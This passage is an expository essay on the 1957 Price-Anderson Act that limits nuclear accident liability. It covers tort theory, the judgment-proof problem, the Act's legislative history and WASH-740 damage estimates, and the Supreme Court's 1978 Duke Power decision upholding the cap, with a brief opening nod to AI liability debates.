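# The Price-Anderson Act and Whether Liability Law Can Accept Catastrophic Risk for the Public

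## Liability limits, uninsurable risk and what accepting a risk means

The Price-Anderson Act is a 1957 United States federal law that limits how much the companies responsible for a nuclear accident have to pay the people it harms. Congress added it to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs civilian nuclear power, and has extended it several times. People who write laws about artificial intelligence have recently returned to it, some to copy it and others to argue against copying it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the comparison by noting that an accident in either industry could cause more harm than any industry is able to pay for.

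The 1954 statute had already ended the government's monopoly on nuclear material and let private companies take part, but they were slow to enter. The U.S. Department of Energy (2021) attributes the delay to uncertainty over what a company would owe after an accident. Congress then limited that liability, which helped encourage private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The limit does not govern how reactors are built and applies only after an accident, but it helped determine whether there would be private reactors at all.

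Congress stated its purposes in a finding that it added to the statute in 1957 and that remains in the U.S. Code. To protect the public and encourage the industry, the United States may pay for "a portion of the damages suffered by the public" and may limit what the liable companies owe. Unless someone else pays the rest, the people harmed by an accident will bear the loss. Did Congress accept that risk on their behalf by writing the rule?

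### What tort liability is for

Tort law is the part of private law that lets an injured person claim money from whoever wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* traces the modern argument about its purpose to Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American jurist who published *The Common Law* in 1881. Holmes thought tort law was meant to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to deter them from creating dangers. He thought it compensated people badly. Litigation is slow and expensive, and it brings money only to people who can show that somebody wronged them, and only if the wrongdoer can afford to pay. If compensation were the purpose, he argued, it would make more sense for everybody to carry their own insurance.

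Economists who study deterrence start from expected harm, the damage an accident would do multiplied by its probability. If a company must pay for every accident it causes, it will spend money on safety until another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. On this view, any further safety costs more than it is worth. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1965 of a collective "Decision for Accidents." A speed limit of five miles an hour, for example, would prevent a great many deaths, but societies choose not to have one. Liability then works as a price on risk, and if the price is right, a company that cares only about profit will take about as much risk as society would want.

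Other theorists, including Ernest Weinrib and Jules Coleman, object that this leaves out the most familiar feature of a lawsuit, which is that a particular person has to pay the particular person they wronged. They understand tort law as corrective justice, the repair of a wrong between two parties. The disagreement matters for liability limits. If a government fund paid every victim of an accident in full, Holmes's complaint about compensation would no longer apply. But a corrective-justice theorist could still say that the wrongdoer had repaired nothing, and an economist would point out that the wrongdoer did not have to pay and so had little reason to be careful.

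### When the damage exceeds what the firm owns

Compensation and deterrence both depend on the defendant being able to pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) analyzes the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility can lose at most $100 million, so every accident with losses above that amount costs it the same.

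If a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. If the legislature caps liability at $1 billion, the firm's expected loss falls to $100,000 a year.

| What the firm can lose | Firm's expected loss per year | Expected loss per year left to others | Harm that one more dollar of safety would still prevent when the firm stops spending |
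|---|---|---|---|
| The full $100 billion | $10 million | $0 | $1 |
| Its assets of $10 billion | $1 million | $9 million | $10 |
| A cap of $1 billion | $100,000 | $9.9 million | $100 |

The last column comes from Shavell's model. Let *x* be what the firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *L* the loss. The total cost to society, *x + p(x)L*, is smallest when −*p′(x)L* = 1, meaning the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so it stops spending where −*p′(x)y* = 1. Another dollar of care would still prevent *L/y* dollars of expected harm, which is ten in the example, or a hundred under the cap. A safety upgrade that costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would spare the public $5 million a year in expected harm. The firm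 would decline it, because the upgrade would save the firm only $500,000 a year, or $50,000 under the cap.

Shavell separates this failure of care from a failure in the decision to engage in the activity. Suppose the plant brings its owner, and everyone else, a benefit of $5 million a year, not counting accidents. Nobody should build it if the expected harm is $10 million, but a firm that expects to lose only $1 million builds it anyway. This bears on the puzzle about the 1957 law because a limit on damages changes the calculation a company makes before it builds.

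Even without the cap, victims collect only $10 billion of the $100 billion they lost. With the cap, they collect $1 billion. The firm could not have paid the $90 billion above its assets, with or without a statute. It could have paid the $9 billion between the cap and its assets, but the cap leaves that money with the firm's owners.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the effect the model predicts. Trout also finds the model too simple, because it counts only what a firm owns today and leaves out the future profits that bankruptcy would destroy, as well as everything managers care about besides money. That seems right, so the factor of ten in the example probably overstates how careless such a firm would be. But a cap also weakens the restraint that future profits provide, since a firm that can pay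 its capped share and stay in business keeps those profits. Trout notes another complication, raised by the economist T. Randolph Beard. A firm heading for bankruptcy spends on safety partly with money that would otherwise have gone to its victims, so safety costs it less and it might even buy too much. This incentive to overspend shrinks as accidents become less likely, so it gives little reassurance about catastrophes.

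Insurance is the standard remedy, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. Full cover in the example would cost at least $10 million a year, and $9 million of that would pay for losses the firm would never otherwise bear. The legislature therefore has to make insurance compulsory. The firm then pays for the whole expected harm through its premium, so it makes the right decision about whether to build. However, Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concluded that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to reduce care when they cannot. His earlier paper gives the example of a utility with $200 million of its own and a compulsory $1 billion policy. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may spend less on training than it would without the policy, when its own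 $200 million would be at risk.

Direct safety regulation has the opposite weakness. A regulator can order the training if it knows what to order, but a firm that obeys every rule pays nothing for the harm that remains possible, so it still has too much reason to engage in the activity. Shavell suggested that a combination of policies would probably work best.

All this assumes that an insurer will sell the policy. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of liability cover commercially, which would leave $80 billion in the example uninsured. A risk is uninsurable in this sense when the possible loss is too large, or too poorly known, for private insurers to cover in full. A legislature can then forbid the activity, leave victims to bear the uninsured losses, or find someone else to pay, usually the taxpayer.

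### The legal instruments

A liability cap is a legal maximum on the total that those responsible for an accident must pay, whatever the damage. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap does not limit the risk of harm. By the reasoning above, a cap may increase that risk.

Strict liability requires a defendant to pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The usual alternative is negligence, which requires the injured person to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence can produce better care from a judgment-proof firm, one with too few assets to pay for all the harm it might cause, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing and so gains more by meeting it. But a careful firm then pays for none of the accidents that still happen, so even a rich firm has too much reason to engage in the activity.

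Channelling means directing all liability for an accident to one party, usually the plant's operator. Victims know whom to sue, and the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts are protected from their claims.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay what another party owes. Like a cap, it relieves the company, but it moves the debt to someone else instead of reducing it. A backstop is a government commitment to cover losses above what private insurance and industry funds pay. Some of these commitments are firmer than others. For nuclear damage above the cap, the U.S. Code provides that Congress will review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. This commits Congress to deliberate, but it sets no money aside and leaves a later Congress to decide what is necessary.

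Most countries with nuclear power use several of these instruments at once. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear liability* describes the common pattern as strict liability, channelled to the operator and capped, with compulsory insurance or other financial security. The agency says this pattern was adopted to spare the industry a "potentially ruinous liability burden" and because ordinary tort rules were thought likely to hamper victims seeking adequate and timely compensation. Victims are therefore partly exchanging any compensation above the cap for an easier claim against a defendant who has money. In a small accident, they gain. In a very large one, they may collect more than under ordinary law if the cap exceeds the firm's own assets and is matched by insurance, but they may collect less if the cap is below those assets.

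### Four decisions that a legislature can make separately

A legislature dealing with a dangerous industry can decide whether to permit the activity, and it can set the safety standard or have a regulator set it. It can also allocate the losses from an accident among the operator, its suppliers, the rest of the industry and the state, and determine how much victims will actually receive. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, a summary of the nuclear statute, shows licensing, safety duties and liability limits as distinct parts of one law.

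Congress has sometimes made one of these decisions and left another open. In 1954 it permitted private reactors without deciding who would bear the cost of a disaster. It later did nearly the reverse in a law covering drugs and other products for use in a declared medical emergency. The law shielded defendants from suit except for willful misconduct, and victims could instead accept payment from a special fund if Congress later appropriated money for it (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

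This separation is a reason not to read too much into a liability cap. Lawmakers who limit liability may believe that the regulator has already dealt with safety and that they are deciding only who pays. But if no company will build without the cap, the cap in effect permits construction, whatever its sponsors believe.

### What it means to accept a risk

Engineers and managers use "risk acceptance" fairly precisely. *Risk Acceptance*, a glossary page from the International Association of Drilling Contractors, gives an international standard's definition, "informed decision to take a particular risk". It also gives an oil and gas industry definition, in which a company or its stakeholders consider the residual risk, meaning the chance of serious harm that remains after all required precautions, and conclude that an activity should continue.

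A company that accepts a risk to its own drilling rig is mostly deciding about its own property, but a legislature decides for other people, many of whom will never hear of the vote. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued that anyone judging whether a risk is acceptable must consider the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed (Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*). Theories of consent address whether a vote by representatives can stand in for those views, but applying such a theory to a particular law requires answering five simpler questions first.

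It matters what lawmakers knew about the worst case and whether they said they were accepting the risk. A decision is hardly informed if nobody had estimated the damage, or if few had read the estimate. Lawmakers can pass a cap to help a young industry or for claimants' convenience, without anyone mentioning an accident whose damage would exceed it.

If the Treasury pays for damage above the liability limit, the public has accepted a cost that falls on all taxpayers. If the victims bear it, the cost falls on whoever happened to live nearby. People exposed to the risk may also have given up a claim against a supplier but been spared the need to prove carelessness. The worth of each change depends on what a court would otherwise have awarded and what a defendant could have paid.

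*Risk acceptance*, an entry in the dictionary of the data-storage trade group SNIA, adds to the standard's definition that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. The Price-Anderson Act has an end date, so Congress has to reconsider it from time to time. The latest extension, in 2024, set that date at December 31, 2065.

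## The Price-Anderson Act of 1957

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned every American reactor and its fuel, so no company could be held liable as a reactor owner. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies build and run reactors with a construction permit and then an operating license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to companies, but each company had to agree that the government would not be liable for any damage the fuel caused.

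Nuclear contractors were used to broad indemnities. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had provided them because contractors could not buy ordinary insurance against the hazard, according to Brown (2021), in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*. Brown wrote for a group of energy contractors that still benefit from such indemnities, so the history's dates are more reliable than its praise for the law.

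Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned Congress in 1954, before the new Act passed, that a major accident could do more damage than any contractor or insurer could pay for. Congress took no action, since no private reactor would start up for years.

At first the companies disagreed about how much the lack of insurance mattered. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison, New York's electric utility, testified that it would not delay the company's reactor, though it might deter smaller firms. By March 1956 Consolidated Edison was willing to build the reactor but not to fuel it until the insurance problem was solved, and other utilities said they would not even start construction. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation for both houses of Congress, complained that companies that had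 campaigned for private nuclear power were now "putting their big toe in the water" and asking the government for an incentive.

### What insurers would cover

In 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. They concluded that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. No single insurer could take on such a risk, so the companies formed three pools. By May 1956 the pools could offer a little over $60 million of cover for each site, while no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million.

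The insurers considered this their full share of the problem and wanted the government to deal with anything larger. But an advisory panel appointed by the Joint Committee reported in January 1956 that a lack of insurance would not hold up private reactors for at least two or three years, and that a federal program should be a last resort.

### How the government's share became $500 million

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on government indemnity in May and June 1956, published as *Governmental Indemnity* (1956). The AEC proposed that the government pay for all damage above the private insurance, with no ceiling. Harold Price, who headed the AEC's licensing division, testified that nobody could estimate the worst loss, so no particular limit had a sound basis.

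The committee's own bill set a limit of $500 million, a number suggested by the committee's staff director, James Ramey. In an interview with the historian John W. Johnson, Ramey called it a compromise between companies that wanted unlimited indemnity and members of Congress who wanted none (Johnson 1990, *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*). Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman and a former insurance agent, accepted it because he doubted that budget-minded colleagues would vote for "a blank check." The figure was therefore based on a guess about what Congress would pass rather than on the damage an accident might do.

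Anderson soon found some support for it. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, testified that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat would cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. Anderson asked whether $500 million on top of the private insurance would not be nearly complete coverage. Libby answered only that the estimates might not be upper limits.

On June 13 the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, sent the committee revised figures. Libby had measured reactors by their heat, and a power station produces several times as much heat as electricity. At a station generating 200 megawatts of electricity, the worst accident could cause $900 million in damage. General Electric was working on a station of that size at Dresden, Illinois. The committee approved the bill less than two weeks later and left the limit unchanged.

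The AEC commissioners had by then decided not to press their objections. One of them, Harold Vance, told the committee that passing a bill that session mattered more than which one. Congress passed neither. Committee Democrats also wanted the government to build its own reactors, and when the House rejected that plan, their leaders held back the indemnity bill. Anderson used the delay to ask the AEC for a proper study of what an accident would do.

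### WASH-740

The Atomic Energy Commission assigned a study of reactor accidents to Brookhaven National Laboratory and received it in March 1957, days before new hearings began. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* is better known by its document number, WASH-740.

Its authors imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, or between 100 and 200 megawatts of electricity, beside a large body of water about thirty miles from a major city. It had been running for 180 days, long enough for its fuel to fill with fission products, the radioactive fragments left when uranium atoms split. They then worked out the harm to the public from three accidents:

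- If the fission products escaped from the core but the containment building held, probably nobody outside would be hurt. The losses would come from evacuation and from land that people could not use.
- If the radioactive gases, the iodine and 1 percent of the strontium reached the open air, between 2 and 900 people would die and between 10 and 13,000 would be injured.
- If half of all the fission products reached the open air, as many as 3,400 people would die and 43,000 would be injured. Property damage would be between $500,000 and about $7 billion.

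The ranges are wide because the study repeated the calculation for dry and rainy weather, day and night, and two sizes of radioactive particle. Under a favorable combination of these conditions, even the largest release would have killed nobody. The study used pessimistic values where it was uncertain, but it also warned that some conditions could do more damage than its worst case, and it declined to give an upper limit. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* adds that the $7 billion of damage would be spread over 150,000 square miles, an area slightly larger than Montana.

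The $500 million indemnity and $60 million of insurance totaled $560 million. The table compares that sum with the highest property damage estimate the committee received each time.

| Estimate | Assumed accident | Highest property damage | Share that $560 million would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libby, May 1956 | Full release, 100 megawatts of heat | $200 million | All |
| Fields, June 1956 | Full release, 100 megawatts of electricity | $600 million | 93% |
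| Fields, June 1956 | Full release, 200 megawatts of electricity | $900 million | 62% |
| WASH-740, March 1957 | Half release, 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity | $7 billion | 8% |

If a court had divided the fund in proportion to losses in the $7 billion case, a family that lost a $10,000 house would have received less than $800, because the fund would also have had to pay for deaths and injuries.

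WASH-740 called the probability of a major reactor accident "exceedingly low," but added that nobody knew how low. Reactors had a good safety record but too short a history for statistics. Nobody had reliable enough data on components to calculate the probability from their possible failures. That left expert opinion, and many experts declined to give a figure. The few who did put the chance of a major release outside the containment building at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year. WASH-740 warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

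They still used these estimates for one projection. If the country had a hundred reactors, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an accident that killed 3,000 people, it would have one such accident every thousand years, or three deaths a year on average. Each American would then have about a 1-in-50-million chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for a car accident. The comparison is a fair measure of personal danger but is little help to a legislature deciding liability, because the deaths would happen all at once. An accident that killed 3,000 people in one day and contaminated half a county would exhaust a $560 million limit, even though three deaths a year would never come near it.

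### The 1957 hearings and the vote

The new hearings ran from March 25 to 27, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published the 288-page record as *Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1957). Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, opened by presenting WASH-740. He stressed the experts' belief that a major accident was very improbable and told the committee that the study showed why it should pass the bill.

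McCune appeared the next day and threatened that General Electric would stop work at Dresden if Congress did not pass the bill that session. All the company's civilian reactor contracts had clauses that would halt work if it could not get liability protection. When asked whether the company would leave the business altogether, McCune answered that there would be no market to stay in without protection. The insurance pools also supported the bill. Nearly all the opposition came from officials of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, which was already fighting the AEC's permit for an experimental reactor near Detroit.

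It is unclear how seriously the committee should have taken McCune. Industry representatives had privately assured Strauss the previous summer that a delay would not hold up their reactors. In early 1957 Strauss told Republican leaders that companies were still investing because they were confident the bill would pass. The companies were evidently willing to build for a while without a law as long as they expected to get one, but Congress never found out what they would have done if it had refused.

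Holifield was the only committee member to dissent. He objected to the bill as a subsidy and cited the damage estimates in WASH-740. On July 1 he and Representative Melvin Price of Illinois, the House sponsor, debated it for two hours before so few colleagues that the House struggled to keep a quorum. Holifield proposed barring the AEC from licensing any reactor that its committee of outside safety advisers had reported against. The House voted that down heavily and passed the bill by voice vote, which left no record of how individual members voted. The Senate passed it on August 16 without significant opposition, and President Eisenhower signed it on September 2.

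In *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, Mazuzan and Walker write that the chamber was empty because House members relied on the Joint Committee for nuclear expertise and usually approved whatever it recommended. Johnson ranks the book among the best writings on the Act. Mazuzan and Walker worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which succeeded the AEC in regulating reactors, but they state that it placed no restrictions on their conclusions.

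### What the statute provided

The Act required a reactor's owner to carry insurance in an amount the AEC set, about $60 million for a large power plant. The government would indemnify the owner for up to $500 million above that. The sum of the two was the liability cap, and if claims exceeded the cap, a federal court would divide the money among the victims.

Suppliers did not need policies of their own. Victims could still sue the company that had designed the reactor or made a faulty valve, but the owner's insurance and the federal indemnity would pay whatever that company owed. The protection extended even to companies with no role in the plant, such as an airline whose negligence caused a plane to crash into the reactor (Reitze and Rowe, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 1987). Johnson writes that one of the main reasons for covering suppliers was to protect small firms with few assets. But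 the same clause also protected General Electric and Westinghouse.

The government charged for the indemnity at the insistence of the White House budget office, which argued that free protection would be a subsidy. The fee was $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of heat, according to *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry* (1990), a note in a Columbia University law journal. For the reactor in WASH-740, that comes to $15,000 a year, or $30 for each million dollars of cover. The private pools charged at least $1,000 for every million, including the sixtieth, the last below the government's layer. Almost any accident that used up the sixtieth million would also reach the sixty-first, so the two prices should have been fairly close. Insurers' expenses explain some of the gap, as does their promise to return much of the premium after ten years if losses stayed low. But they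 charged more than thirty times the government's price, which suggests that insurers, with their own money at stake, were much less sure that a catastrophe was remote.

Congress gave the AEC ten years, until August 1967, to sign new indemnity agreements, but a reactor licensed before the deadline kept its protection afterwards.

Anderson also attached conditions to the bill. They made the AEC's safety advisers a permanent statutory body, required the advisers to review every power reactor and publish their reports, and required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application. People living near a proposed plant would at least learn what the advisers thought of it. The AEC disliked these conditions but accepted them to get the indemnity.

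The 1957 Act gave victims no claim on anyone for losses above the cap, so they would have had to hope that a later Congress would compensate them. Committee members expected Congress to vote more money after a disaster, and Reitze and Rowe point out that the 1975 clause promising a congressional review merely wrote this expectation into the statute.

### The update that Congress did not see

In 1964 the AEC began to revise WASH-740, well before the 1967 deadline. The results were worse than in 1957. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new estimates as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of property damage. The cap would have covered about 3 percent of the property damage.

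The AEC never finished the revision and, by Johnson's account, tried to keep it secret. On June 18, 1965, its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that damage "would not be less and under some circumstances would be substantially more" than the earlier study had found. That was all the AEC officially told the committee about the results. The AEC released the working papers in June 1973.

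Seaborg addressed the letter to Holifield, who had become the committee's chairman and changed his mind about the Act. Johnson suggests that the industry's conduct since 1957 had persuaded him. The Senate approved a ten-year extension that August without debate, and the House followed in September by 337 votes to 30. The new law reduced the government's share as private insurance grew, while keeping the total available to victims at $560 million.

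Congress did improve the victims' position in court in 1966. The 1957 Act had left them to sue under state law. In some states they might have to prove that the operator had been careless, or might find that the deadline for suing had passed before they fell ill. David Cavers, a Harvard law professor, proposed that companies protected by the Act should give up such defences in advance. Congress adopted the idea for any accident that the AEC declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," meaning a substantial release of radiation beyond the site that was likely to cause significant injury or damage.

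After such a declaration, a company could no longer argue that the victim had also been careless, that an unforeseeable event had intervened, or that the victim had known of the danger and accepted it (assumption of risk). It also could not use a shorter state deadline to block a suit filed within ten years of the accident, a period Congress later extended to twenty. The result was close to strict liability. But no court could review the agency's decision on whether an accident qualified, and victims still had to prove that radiation from the plant had caused their illness. Reitze and Rowe consider proving causation the main obstacle in radiation cases, because courts have often resisted statistical evidence and a cancer may appear decades after exposure.

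It seems odd that Congress barred companies from arguing that a plant's neighbors had agreed to the danger, yet kept its own cap on how much those neighbors could collect.

### Did Congress accept the risk or discount it?

The Joint Committee's members knew that a catastrophe was possible. Harold Price told them in 1956 that the AEC wanted a law because it could not guarantee that a catastrophe would never happen. Senator Henry Jackson warned Anderson not to assume that an accident would do little damage just because it was unlikely. In his dissent that year, Holifield told colleagues that an aye vote meant they were "willing to take the gamble" with human lives as well as money. Anderson himself had asked for WASH-740, and the committee had the $7 billion estimate before it approved the final bill.

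Evidence also suggests that they thought the risk too remote to matter. Anderson asked in 1956 why an indemnity was necessary when the AEC was taking so many precautions, then reasoned that if the hazard was slight, the government could safely promise to pay. Reitze and Rowe list the remoteness of an accident among the Act's premises. People who hold that view have little reason to care about the size of the cap, because they don't expect any accident to reach it.

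Congress did take the risk of a catastrophe into account. The Act was needed because manufacturers and insurers refused to bear that risk, even though they also believed a catastrophe was very unlikely. The low probability made the indemnity look cheap to Congress.

The sponsors defended the ceiling on budgetary grounds. The AEC had offered them a bill under which the government would have paid for all damage above the insurance, but they turned it down because they thought Congress would object to the cost. This left victims to bear most of the worst-case loss, a problem the sponsors seem to have left for a later Congress. It is fair to conclude that the committee knowingly accepted the risk of a disaster and avoided deciding who would pay for most of it. It is harder to argue that Congress as a whole accepted the risk knowingly, since most House members stayed away from the 1957 debate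 and, in 1965, members voted while the AEC was withholding its latest figures.

### The early critics and the sponsors' case

Critics in the law reviews attacked both the liability limits and the 1966 waiver. The Columbia note cites Harold Green's *Nuclear Power: Risk, Liability and Indemnity* (1973) for the charge that Congress set the limits arbitrarily, and Ramey's own account of the $500 million supports that charge. The note also draws on Daniel Meek's 1978 *Stanford Law Review* article, subtitled *Promotion over Public Protection*, to argue that the waiver was worth little. Most courts would probably have held a nuclear plant strictly liable anyway, and about five-sixths of the cancers that radiation causes appear more than twenty years after exposure, too late for even the extended deadline.

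Another objection in the note is that, under any cap on total liability, each victim's payment shrinks as the number of victims grows. After the same radioactive release, people near a city would recover a smaller share of their losses than people in a sparsely populated county.

The sponsors answered that without the Act, victims might get little more than a ruined utility's $60 million of insurance. The Act guaranteed more than nine times as much. Arthur Murphy, a New York lawyer who studied the problem for an industry group in 1956, had argued that the AEC should make sure the public was compensated because it sponsored the industry as well as regulating it. The sponsors also believed nuclear power served the national interest. They worried about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and Johnson notes that the closing of the Suez Canal in 1956 had made some policymakers uneasy about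 imported fuel.

The argument about compensation holds for accidents costing between $60 million and $560 million, if the reactor would have been built without the Act. If McCune was telling the truth, the reactor would not have been built, and its neighbors would not have been exposed to an accident at all. In a larger accident, they also lost any claim on the assets of companies such as General Electric. Reitze and Rowe describe the arrangement as a trade in which victims gave up a possibly larger award that they might never collect for a smaller sum they could count on. Congress made that trade for them, and in the 1970s people living near planned reactors in the Carolinas challenged its constitutionality in court.

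## The Supreme Court's review of the cap in Duke Power (1978)

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas sued Duke Power, the utility building the plants, and the federal agency that licensed them. They asked the court to declare that the Constitution did not allow Congress to cap liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, and they did not seek money. They won before a trial judge in 1977 and lost the next year in the U.S. Supreme Court. All nine justices voted to overturn the trial judge's decision, but only six held that the cap was constitutional. The other three thought the courts should never have heard the case.

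Duke was building the McGuire plant on Lake Norman in North Carolina, about seventeen miles northwest of Charlotte, and the Catawba plant on Lake Wylie in South Carolina. Each plant would have two reactors, with about 1.5 million people living within fifty miles. The trial judge, James McMillan, heard four days of evidence and toured McGuire, which was nearly complete. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, McMillan (1977) praised the competence of Duke's engineers but struck down the cap.

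### McMillan's decision against the cap

Most of the evidence concerned the odds of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and can melt through the steel vessel around it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance at 1 in 20,000 a year for each reactor. Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the chance was about ten times higher. McMillan declined to choose between the two estimates. "The court is not a bookie," he wrote, and he found that an accident above the cap was a real possibility by either estimate. He thought responsible governments do not place that kind of risk on bystanders.

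The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. McMillan held that the cap violated this rule because its amount had no rational relation to the possible losses, it gave companies less reason to be careful, and it gave victims nothing adequate in exchange for the claims they lost.

Courts also read a guarantee of equal protection into the Fifth Amendment. Judge McMillan held that the Act violated it because all of society would benefit from nuclear power, while the cost of a disaster would fall on whoever happened to be in the path of the fallout.

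Duke pointed to other liability limits that courts had upheld, such as the treaty limit on what airlines owed for deaths on international flights. Judge McMillan answered that an airline passenger can stay home, but a reactor's neighbor "has no option at all." The neighbors could not insure themselves either because, according to the plaintiffs' insurance expert, the nuclear industry had already bought nearly all the coverage that private insurers were willing to sell.

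### Why the neighbors could sue

Federal courts may decide only actual disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing. This means the plaintiff must have a real injury that was caused by the challenged action and that winning the case would likely relieve. The cap would cost the neighbors money only after an accident that did more than $560 million in damage, and no such accident had ever happened.

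McMillan found a different injury in the plants' operation, which would warm the lakes where the plaintiffs swam and fished and release small amounts of radiation every day. He also found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish or operate the plants without the Price-Anderson Act. Striking down the cap would therefore probably keep the plants from running and prevent these harms. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning.

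The evidence that the plants depended on the Act came mostly from the industry itself. McMillan quoted General Electric's 1957 threat to stop work at Dresden, along with testimony from 1975, when Congress was considering another extension. By then the large utilities had become less categorical, but their suppliers had not. The manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand wrote that it would have to stop supplying key components without a limit on its liability. Duke told Congress that it was confident in nuclear power but that its investors and suppliers needed the Act. W. S. Lee, a Duke vice president, testified in McMillan's court that he would recommend going ahead without the Act, but only after seeing how many suppliers disappeared.

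Most of these witnesses wanted Congress to pass or renew the law, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The Supreme Court asked only whether McMillan's finding was clearly wrong, without reweighing their testimony. McMillan himself wrote that without the Act there would be either no nuclear plants or some other security for victims. The finding is therefore decent evidence that private companies would not have built these reactors under ordinary tort law, but much weaker evidence that the country would have had no reactors. Some argued that the government would have built them itself, but the Court dismissed this as speculation that had no bearing on standing.

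The finding also matters for risk acceptance because, if the reactors depended on the cap, Congress exposed people living near them to the danger by voting for the cap. The plaintiffs made this argument on the constitutional question, saying the Act could not give them a fair exchange for injuries that could not happen without the Act.

The Court rejected this argument in a footnote. It said the neighbors had never had a right to be free of nuclear power, only a right to sue over harm, which the Act had replaced with another remedy. This is consistent, since a law can create a danger without violating anyone's rights. But the Court counted the reactors as an effect of the Act when it decided whether the neighbors had standing to challenge it, and left them out when it decided whether the neighbors had received a fair exchange.

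Three justices objected to the first step. Potter Stewart saw no real connection between warm lake water and a limit on damages for an accident that might never happen. William Rehnquist tested the theory at oral argument, according to the transcript in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc* (1978). He described a doctor who could afford to practice only because state law limited malpractice awards, and asked whether a healthy neighbor who disliked having the doctor's office across the street could challenge the limit. William Schultz, the plaintiffs' lawyer, said a court would have the power to hear the case but should probably decline.

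Justice John Paul Stevens accused the majority of giving Congress legal advice. He accepted that the country would benefit from a clear answer, but wrote, "We are not statesmen; we are judges." The majority wanted to settle the question, writing that delay would frustrate one of the Act's main purposes, which was to remove doubt about what companies would owe. *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1978) suggested that the decision might matter less for its result than for what would have followed if the Court had voided the Act.

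### Why the Court upheld the cap

Courts presume that economic laws are constitutional unless a challenger shows that the legislature acted arbitrarily or irrationally. The plaintiffs wanted a stricter test because their lives and health were at stake. The Court called the cap "a classic example of an economic regulation" and said its far-reaching consequences were all the more reason to defer to Congress. A stricter test might have endangered other liability limits. McMillan had cited an Illinois decision that struck down a cap on malpractice awards, which may explain why the American Hospital Association joined reactor makers, utilities and insurers in filing briefs against his ruling.

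Under the lenient test, the size of the cap hardly mattered. Chief Justice Warren Burger conceded in the majority opinion that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, and he quoted Chet Holifield's 1974 admission that the Joint Committee had "set an arbitrary figure" because it wanted a base to work from. This reasonably answers the objection that Congress should have picked a better number, since nobody could calculate one. But McMillan had also said that Congress did not need to limit victims' recoveries at all. Congress could have protected the companies and still paid the victims from a larger industry pool or the Treasury. The Court replied that other ways of spreading the risk had no bearing on whether this one was rational.

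The majority considered it extremely unlikely that damage would exceed the cap. It cited the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated a 1 in 20,000 chance per reactor per year of an accident causing nearly $100 million in property damage and only minor health effects, and a 1 in a billion chance of a $14 billion accident. In a footnote, the Court reported the deaths and illnesses that would come soon after the worst accident, but not the later cancers.

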